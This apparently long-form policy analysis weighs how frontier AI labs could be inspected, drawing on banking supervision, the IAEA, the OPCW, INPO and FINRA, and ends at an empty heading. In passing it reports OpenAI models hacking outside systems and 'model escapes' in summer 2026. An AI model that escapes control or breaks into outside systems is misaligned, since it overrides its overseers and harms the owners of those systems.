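Amodei's comparison with banking is useful mainly because it shows what is missing from checks on AI labs. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises many of the largest American banks, keeps examiners inside them all year, and those examiners have legal powers that METR does not have.

| | METR at Anthropic | Examiners in a large American bank |
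|---|---|---|
| **Why they are there** | The company invited them | The law requires supervision |
| **Can the company refuse to show them records?** | Yes | No |
| **Who pays them?** | Donors | The banks, through compulsory fees |
| **What can they publish?** | Their conclusions, with redactions | Very little, apart from formal penalties |
| **What can the supervisor order?** | Nothing | Fines, changes and limits on business |

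METR does have one advantage over bank examiners, in that it can warn the public. Examiners normally have to keep their findings secret, so outsiders may not learn of a problem until the bank is in serious trouble.

Even with strong powers, bank supervisors can miss problems or act too late. The Comptroller's office had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. An AI organisation would need to set a deadline for fixing each problem its evaluators found, and give someone the authority to act if a lab missed the deadline.

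### Why repeated checks matter

Suppose a lab is breaking the rules and each quarterly inspection has a 30% chance of detecting the violation. If the inspections are independent, the chance that all four in a year miss it is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the inspectors have a 76% chance of catching the lab within a year.

Repeated inspections may not be independent. If the inspectors ask the same questions and look in the same places each time, they will probably miss in June whatever they missed in March. In the extreme case, every inspection catches the same 30% of violations, so four inspections are no better than one. In a less extreme case, half of all violations are invisible to the inspectors, and each inspection has a 60% chance of catching any one of the rest. A single inspection still detects 30% of violations on average, but four together detect only 49%.

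In the earlier two-lab example, a lab gained 19 by going fast, so the penalty times the chance of detection had to exceed 19. If the gain comes from a year of breaking the rules, the inspections change the necessary penalty like this:

| Inspections in a year | Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| One, or four that always miss the same things | 30% | 63 |
| Four, with half of violations invisible | 49% | 39 |
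| Four independent inspections | 76% | 25 |
| Eight independent inspections | 94% | 20 |

Adding a different method of checking can therefore reveal more than repeating the old one. A whistleblower, for example, may know about something that no inspector thought to look for. The organisation could also rotate its inspectors, vary what they look at and arrive without warning.

Inspectors also have to catch a violation in time. With independent quarterly checks, the chance of detection is 51% after six months, by which time a lab could have used an unapproved model to build a better one. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI. As compute grows during the pause, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the level at which the other stopped, so the other has less time to respond. In one example, the agreement is sustainable for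 18.9 months. Safety research that both sides carry out and verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but they suggest a long pause would need faster or cheaper inspections as it went on.

### Trade secrets and stolen models

A thorough inspection would reveal information that a lab's competitors would pay for. Labs will resist inspections that expose their methods, and an organisation trying to slow the race should not want those methods to spread either. Inspectors could limit the exposure by examining the evidence on the lab's own computers and taking away only their conclusions. Anthropic's loan of equipment to METR may help in this way, though such a loan could also let a company see what its evaluators are looking at.

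Publishing is harder, because readers can't judge a conclusion without the evidence behind it. Anthropic currently decides what to redact. The organisation could give that decision to an independent arbiter, let a second team of evaluators read the full version, or publish the evidence a year later, when it would be less useful to rivals.

Inspectors are also a target for attackers. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public AI models, and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit (METR, 2026). In May attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that it had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes that neither attack obtained anything sensitive, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. An international body with inspectors in every lab would attract much more capable attackers,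 including intelligence services. The body would be safer if it never held copies of model weights and if each team of inspectors knew the secrets of only one lab.

### False alarms and too few inspectors

Suppose one of ten labs is breaking the rules. Each quarterly inspection has a 30% chance of catching that lab and a 5% chance of wrongly accusing each honest lab. On average, inspectors raise 0.3 correct alarms and 0.45 false ones each quarter, so 60% of their accusations are wrong. An honest lab has a 19% chance of being falsely accused at least once in a year.

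Automatic penalties would therefore punish many honest labs. They would also deter cheating less, since a lab that expects to be penalised anyway has less reason to comply. Over a year, a cheat's chance of setting off an alarm is 57 percentage points higher than an honest lab's, so the penalty in the two-lab example would have to exceed 33 instead of 25. It would be better for an alarm to lead first to a closer investigation, with a right of reply for the lab. If the danger seemed urgent, the organisation could ask for a short halt while it investigated.

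Investigations take skilled people, who are scarce. METR's website lists 25 technical staff. Putting six evaluators into each of five labs would take 30 people, not counting those needed to test models or investigate incidents. Labs want to hire the same people. During the November study, one member of METR's team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

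The organisation could charge labs compulsory fees, like those that banks pay, to fund better salaries and training for inspectors. It could also require inspectors to wait before joining a company they had examined, though that might put some people off the job. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses repeatable tests as well as expertise, according to EconoTimes. Once specialists had designed such tests, less experienced staff could run many of them.

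AI can also do some of the work. Anthropic gave METR free model access for the November study, and METR used most of it to analyse data. But if a lab's own model helps examine evidence about that lab, the evaluators would be wise to repeat the important parts of the analysis with another developer's model.

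## What have nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors achieved?

METR has 25 technical staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which OpenAI took in 2023 as its model for an international AI organisation, has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, more than a third of which pays for inspections and related work. By its own count, the IAEA made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days at such sites in 2023, according to NEI Magazine.

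This is cheap by AI industry standards. The agency's whole budget is less than 1% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November. But governments fund the agency, and they don't always pay on time. The EEAS's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025) mentions a "serious liquidity situation" at the agency because of late payments.

### The nuclear bargain and how inspectors check it

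The IAEA carries out most of its inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that this access depends on compliance with inspections, which makes it an early form of conditional access.

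India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. In 2008 the United States persuaded the main exporters to sell civilian nuclear technology to India anyway, so India got much of what the treaty offers its members without accepting the treaty.

The checks work in five steps:

1. **Declaration.** A country lists its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the designs of its nuclear sites.
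2. **Accounting.** Inspectors compare the records with what they measure. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of material, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should have 110 kg left.
3. **Seals and cameras.** These show whether anyone has moved material between visits.
4. **Visits.** Inspectors count and weigh items, and take samples. In countries that have accepted stronger rules, they can also enter other locations within 24 hours, and sometimes within two. They did this 183 times in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.
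5. **Referral.** If a country breaks its agreement, the IAEA's 35-nation board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The five recognised nuclear powers can each veto them.

Inspectors aim to notice quickly if enough material for one bomb goes missing. The IAEA sets this amount at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Accounting alone can't always detect such a loss. If a large plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on the cameras and seals.

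In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. American security guarantees and the difficulty of building a bomb helped hold the number down, so it is hard to say how much credit inspectors deserve, and the cases in which they failed are more informative.

### Iraq: inspectors looked where they were told to look

Iraq joined the treaty and let inspectors visit its declared sites throughout the 1980s, while spending billions of dollars on a secret weapons programme, part of it in buildings close to those the inspectors visited. The IAEA's rules focused on declared material, and the agency found nothing seriously wrong. It discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors far greater access.

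The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement under which countries declare more of their nuclear activities and accept short-notice visits. Inspectors also began to take swabs, which can reveal traces of nuclear material long after someone has removed it. By 2024, 137 of the 182 countries with full inspection agreements had a protocol in force, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), which republishes the agency's account. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 countries. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

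The stronger methods worked in Iraq itself. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own search teams later found no such programme.

### North Korea: inspectors found the problem early

In 1992, North Korea let in IAEA inspectors and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Within months, laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. The IAEA demanded to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993.

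Under a deal with the United States the following year, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The country expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

Governments therefore had 13 years' warning. They used some of that time well, since the freeze lasted eight years, but China did not want its neighbour to collapse and no government wanted a war. The treaty also lets members withdraw with three months' notice, so a country can learn from civilian nuclear work and then leave.

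### Iran: inspectors lost access

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. The IAEA then spent years reconstructing Iran's past nuclear work, and the Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* says the US withdrawal undermined the deal. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

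IAEA inspectors found that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons makers want. The agency's board declared Iran in breach on 12 June. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined the attack.

Inspectors have not been able to visit Iran's bombed nuclear sites since the strikes. They returned to some undamaged sites in 2025, but the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026). The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, so inspectors have missed about 17 in a row. They also don't know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan is, though they were due to visit it on the day the strikes began, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear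 agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026).

Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the American president is threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It also fears that information from inspections will leak, and it complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for details of its programme. Members of its parliament have debated leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

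An AI organisation could face the same difficulty. A list of a country's largest data centres, with their power supplies and security arrangements, would help anyone who wanted to sabotage them. A government that expected an attack would have a reason to keep such sites off the list, even if it was following the rules there.

### Chemical weapons: one rule for everyone

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is much smaller, with about 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million a year. It enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member countries, according to Heydenrych, in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*. The convention holds all members to the same rules. Each must give up its chemical weapons, including the United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stocks.

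Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed them while inspectors watched. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. The destruction was still a remarkable success, though armies had come to see chemical weapons as less useful than others they had.

The OPCW also inspects private companies, because many chemicals used in weapons also have ordinary uses. The convention sorts chemicals by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them, and companies that handle more than a set amount must declare it. Each member has a national authority that collects the declarations and escorts the inspectors. Before the pandemic, the OPCW inspected about 240 of roughly 5,000 eligible plants a year. That averages about one visit per plant every 20 years, though the OPCW visits riskier plants more often.

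Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets, much as AI labs do. One solution was to set the inspectors' analysis software to show only whether a sample contains chemicals relevant to the convention. American chemical manufacturers helped negotiate the convention and supported it.

The convention also lets any member that suspects cheating demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member council can stop it. No country has ever used this right, though several have accused others of keeping secret weapons. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and might face a similar demand in return. The right may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that. An AI organisation would do better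 to let its own staff choose which labs to visit than to wait for one government to accuse another.

### Syria: the declared weapons and the rest

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American airstrikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation removed them during a civil war. But the declaration was incomplete, and chemical attacks continued.

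Investigators from the OPCW and the UN blamed the Syrian government for several chemical attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation in 2017. The next year OPCW members voted to let the organisation name attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for gassing civilians. Rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, and the OPCW restored the rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026).

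| Case | What inspectors found | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| **Iraq before 1991** | Almost nothing | Dismantled the programme after a war |
| **Iraq in 2003** | No revived nuclear programme, correctly | Invaded anyway |
| **North Korea** | A false declaration, within months | Won an eight-year freeze but did not prevent a bomb |
| **Iran** | Little before 2002, a great deal afterwards | Imposed sanctions, made a deal, abandoned it, then bombed |
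| **Syria** | Gaps in the declaration, and who was behind several attacks | Removed the declared weapons; Russia blocked stronger action |

The inspectors' worst failures were at sites nobody had told them about. When they had a lead and could follow it, they were usually right, but what happened next depended on the major powers. That dependence is a bad sign for any plan to send AI violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China, home to most of the leading labs, both have a veto. An AI organisation would need penalties that take effect without the council's approval, such as the trade restrictions that members would write into their own laws under jurisdictional certification.

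### How well does the comparison fit AI?

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, think these precedents should guide AI policy. Their paper *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) argues that the world has governed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. The Elders, a group of former leaders that Robinson then chaired, had already called in 2023 for a global system based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA. The next year she told the group's readers that voluntary agreements among companies and a few countries were not enough.

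Rival governments have let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive sites, which few people would have predicted in 1945. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and suggests that an AI agency could also start small and grow.

A more damaging objection, from *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), is that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of material, but inspectors have no equivalent way to measure AI capabilities. An inspector can weigh uranium without knowing how to build a bomb, but testing what a model can do requires an inspector about as capable as the model. Copying the IAEA without solving this problem would, in the paper's words, transfer "the institutional form without its epistemic foundation".

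Nuclear accounting also works because removing material leaves a shortfall, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. A bomb needs about as much uranium today as it did in 1970, so the IAEA can keep its 25 kg threshold unchanged, but a compute threshold has to keep falling to cover models with the same abilities.

Advanced chips are a partial answer because inspectors can count them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the OPCW's control of the ingredients for chemical weapons as a good precedent for controlling compute. The comparison with weapons inspections therefore works much better for limiting large training runs than for judging whether a finished model is safe.

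*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews another objection from critics, that governments agree less about AI than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. But governments were not very united then either. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and the IAEA did not open until 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima. Disagreement today therefore does not prove that an AI agency is impossible, but a similar wait would be far too long for anyone who shares Amodei's fears about the next 12 months.

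The larger problem for AI is that the nuclear bargain does little to restrain the five recognised nuclear powers. They accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites that they choose to offer, and the agency has no authority over their arsenals. An AI treaty with the same structure would stop most countries from building frontier models while leaving the United States and China free to race. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals through a separate series of treaties with each other, which included inspections of each other's sites. Those treaties were fragile too. Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2023, and the last treaty expired in February 2026.

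Argentina and Brazil are a more hopeful example of rivals who slowed down together. Each had a secret enrichment programme and suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In 1991 they set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites, and the IAEA checks both. However, neither country was close to a bomb, and their new civilian governments had already begun to trust each other.

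The OPCW is closer to what most people propose for frontier AI. It applies the same rules to powerful countries as to others, inspects private companies, sets thresholds for declarations and protects trade secrets. But chemical companies gave up little that they wanted to sell, while a frontier lab might have to delay its main product. The United States also weakened the rules for itself. Its 1998 law forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis and lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. Congress demanded these protections for chemical plants, and it would probably want at least as much protection for OpenAI and Anthropic.

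## Can an industry police itself?

A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs or pays for, and that makes rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency. It offers something to both Congress, which would probably accept American inspectors more readily than foreign ones, and the labs, which would like a say in who inspects them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one for frontier AI, and it would have to discipline the companies that pay for it.

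### How a public plan became a private one

On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

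Under Hassabis's plan, labs would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Industry would pay most of the watchdog's costs, because good testers and large amounts of compute are expensive. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) highlights that the watchdog could coordinate a slowdown if tests revealed a major risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with Amodei's preference at the time for a federal agency that could block a model from its first day.

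Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, helped the Trump administration develop its own plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The government had issued the June order against Anthropic and asked OpenAI for significant changes to a model before release, and both companies thought officials had overreacted. The labs therefore had a practical reason to want the regulator, since a standing body with published tests would at least be more predictable.

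That version stalled because too few people in the administration backed a draft executive order from the White House (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It was opposed by Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who reportedly advised Trump personally to drop the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). In August the government instead offered a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but kept the details private, which annoyed smaller labs (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

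Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then went ahead without the government. Their representatives had been meeting regularly since July, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of the year or early in 2027. They do not appear to have launched it by early December.

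### What the authority would do

A Chinese summary of that report, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four main jobs:

- support outside tests of models before deployment;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- accredit independent auditors.

Of these, accrediting auditors could matter most. A respected accreditor would make it harder for labs to shop around for a lenient auditor, provided it was willing to strike off any auditor who had been too lenient with one of its own founders.

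The working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, the government's testing centre, which some members consider too small for the work. It also has not decided who can join. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, though the authority could cover them later if their models became capable enough. No one has said what would happen to a lab that breaks the rules.

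The list also omits a power that was in Hassabis's plan. Tests, incident reports and audits could make models safer, but none stops a lab from starting its next training run. To slow the race, the authority would need rules about timing, such as the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out alone. Rivals who agree on timing, however, risk breaking antitrust law.

The group has considered prominent people for its leadership, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, is on the list of possible scientific advisers. The group had reportedly not yet approached some of the people on the list. A chief executive with a reputation to lose might stand up to the founders, but only if the founders couldn't easily dismiss them or cut the budget.

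### Promises at the White House

Five days after the news of the authority, on 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general.) The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, so the accord includes two firms whose leaders had resisted the standards body. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should have:

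1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during both training and deployment. They should also keep models from hacking into outside systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

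Banks organise risk management in much the same way. The fourth layer addresses a real weakness, because executives can overrule a safety team that reports only to them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee would have given those staff another place to take their warnings, though it might not have taken their side.

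The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as more or less settled. A public promise can still have some legal consequences. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who could sue if the company misled them about its controls. But such a suit would punish a false statement, so a company that openly dropped a layer would probably be safe.

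Companies made similar commitments to President Biden in 2023. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these eight commitments. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies may have good reasons not to describe their security in public, so their true record could be better. Outsiders can't tell, which is why the accord's third layer is worth having.

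The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's existing attempt at cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes reports on how to test models and write safety policies, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It set up a safety research fund of more than $10 million, which is small compared with METR's recent funding. The Forum has helped labs compare methods, but it does not license or punish anyone. Someone who had been involved in its work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation mainly to respond to public worry.

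### Nuclear power: peers who could embarrass each other

The best-known success of self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes INPO staff as well as engineers and managers on loan from other utilities. They watch people work, look for bad habits as well as broken rules, and grade the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps its reports from the public, but it shares the grades with other utilities' chief executives, whose opinion a utility's chief executive cares about most. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who interviewed many of those involved for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes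 an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives the grades of every company, by name.

The utilities have money at stake as well as their reputations. They own a mutual insurance company that requires INPO membership and sets premiums partly according to the grades. Federal law also gives each reactor owner a direct financial interest in the safety of every other owner's plants. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every owner in the country must contribute, up to a maximum that is now more than $150 million per reactor.

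Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, showed how far this pressure could go. INPO had criticised its management for years, and the owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done little. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then went over the managers' heads, writing in early 1988 that the conduct at the plant was an embarrassment to the industry. The company's chairman and president left soon afterwards, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

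INPO helped to remove the leaders of a large company, something regulators rarely manage, but it succeeded only after the government had closed the plant. It had known about the problems for years. Rees treats the NRC as essential to INPO's power. A chief executive who ignored INPO knew that the NRC could step in with much harsher remedies.

The nuclear industry did become safer. In 2010 INPO's chief executive told the commission investigating the BP oil spill that a typical plant had suffered seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and now had none. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Since every utility joined INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a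 hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed. Acid had eaten away the steel, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure.

The American nuclear industry is an awkward precedent for AI because its utilities mostly did not compete with one another. In the 1980s each typically had a monopoly in its own region, and state regulators let it charge customers for most of its approved costs. A utility lost no customers by showing a neighbour how to prevent an accident, or by closing a reactor for an extra month while its neighbour kept running.

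Later evidence weakens this objection slightly. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that competed in electricity markets. Catherine Hausman (2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, and found that safety did not worsen after the sales and improved on some measures. Competition evidently does not always harm safety. But a reactor earns nothing during an unplanned shutdown, so its owner has a financial reason to keep it running smoothly, whereas an AI lab that tests a model for three more months gives up sales to make it safer.

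### Chemicals: a code without penalties

Chemical companies do compete, and their attempt at self-regulation went less well. In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian companies started a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. During the 1990s the association did not require outside checks on whether they did, and it is not known to have expelled anyone for ignoring the codes.

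Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme worked. They used government data on toxic releases from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others already. The whole industry got cleaner over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, since a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others.

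The comparison is flawed because companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have expected their pollution to be harder to cut. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this with a statistical method that separates the effect of the programme from the reasons for joining. Using data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of reductions.

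The same two economists also studied accidents and found nearly the opposite. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. Both estimates depend on the correction working, which makes them less reliable than results from a randomised trial. But if both are right, the programme's codes changed behaviour in one area and not in the other.

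One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. Members therefore had their own reasons to learn from each other about accidents, but needed someone to make them act on pollution. An AI standards body might show the same split. Labs would probably share ways to prevent model theft, because theft hurts the lab, but be much slower to hold back a profitable model whose dangers fall mainly on other people.

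The American association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s. These studies therefore describe the programme at its weakest. That version is also the closest to the White House accord, except that the accord does ask for an outside auditor.

### Brokers: real powers, and many repeat offenders

FINRA is far more powerful than either. It oversees about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 people. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong, so a firm that FINRA expels has to close that business. FINRA also bars roughly 200 people in a typical recent year. A bar usually ends a person's career because they can no longer work for any member firm.

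The SEC oversees FINRA. It approves FINRA's rules, inspects it, and hears appeals from people it has punished. This kind of oversight mattered in the 1990s. William Christie and Paul Schultz (1994) noticed that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, and customers paid for it. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police those dealers, but they were influential in running it, so without the SEC they would have been the main people with the power to correct it. The SEC investigated, censured the organisation in 1996 for failing to do its job, and got it to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years.

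Even so, a good deal of misconduct persists. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used FINRA's public records to follow every financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people. They found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, such as a settled customer complaint, a regulatory penalty or a dismissal after allegations of wrongdoing. At some of the largest firms, the share was above 15%. About a third of those with a record were repeat offenders, and an adviser with a past offence was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new one.

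About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Of every 100 advisers caught, about 50 kept their jobs and 22 moved to another firm, so about 72 were still advising clients a year later. The firms that hired them already tended to have more misconduct than other firms.

These figures don't show that FINRA fails, because there is no American brokerage industry without it to compare. The research also relies on FINRA's own records, and since 2022 FINRA has been able to make firms with unusually bad histories set money aside for customers. The study does show that strong powers help only when a regulator uses them. FINRA could have barred many more of the repeat offenders than it did.

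### Why the results differ

| | Worst penalty | Government behind it | Does one failure hurt every member? | Do members compete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **INPO** | Higher premiums or loss of insurance | The NRC can close a plant | Yes, in reputation and in money | Hardly, in its early decades |
| **Responsible Care in the 1990s** | Expulsion, apparently never used | Pollution laws, but nobody enforced the codes | Partly | Yes |
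| **FINRA** | A ban from the industry | The SEC, and compulsory membership | Partly | Yes |
| **Planned AI authority** | Not decided | None planned | Partly | Intensely |

The three cases differ in too many ways to prove which condition matters most. But the two-lab race example helps explain why a shared reputation helped INPO so much. A disaster would hurt both labs, which makes them hostages of each other in Rees's sense, yet they still go fast for a better chance at the prize. A utility won no prize for getting ahead of one in a distant state, so even a moderate share of the loss was enough to make it care about safety.

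Frontier labs share less of the loss from one another's failures than nuclear companies do, and they compete for far more. After Three Mile Island, the public turned against nuclear power as a whole because hardly anyone could choose which company's reactor supplied their home. Someone who loses faith in ChatGPT can easily switch to Claude, so a small scandal at one lab may help its rivals. A large scandal might lead governments to impose rules on every lab. The model escapes of summer 2026 came close to this because they involved so many companies at once. Labs might therefore cooperate quite well to prevent catastrophes that would discredit the industry, but much less well to prevent smaller failures.

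Penalties have to compensate for imperfect detection. If the authority's worst penalty is expulsion and its evaluators catch half of all violations, then membership must be worth more than 38 to a lab in the two-lab example, where winning the whole race is worth 100. Membership that only gives a lab a logo for its website isn't worth that much. FINRA membership is worth a great deal to a broker because the broker can't legally do business without it.

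### What could give the labs' authority some force?

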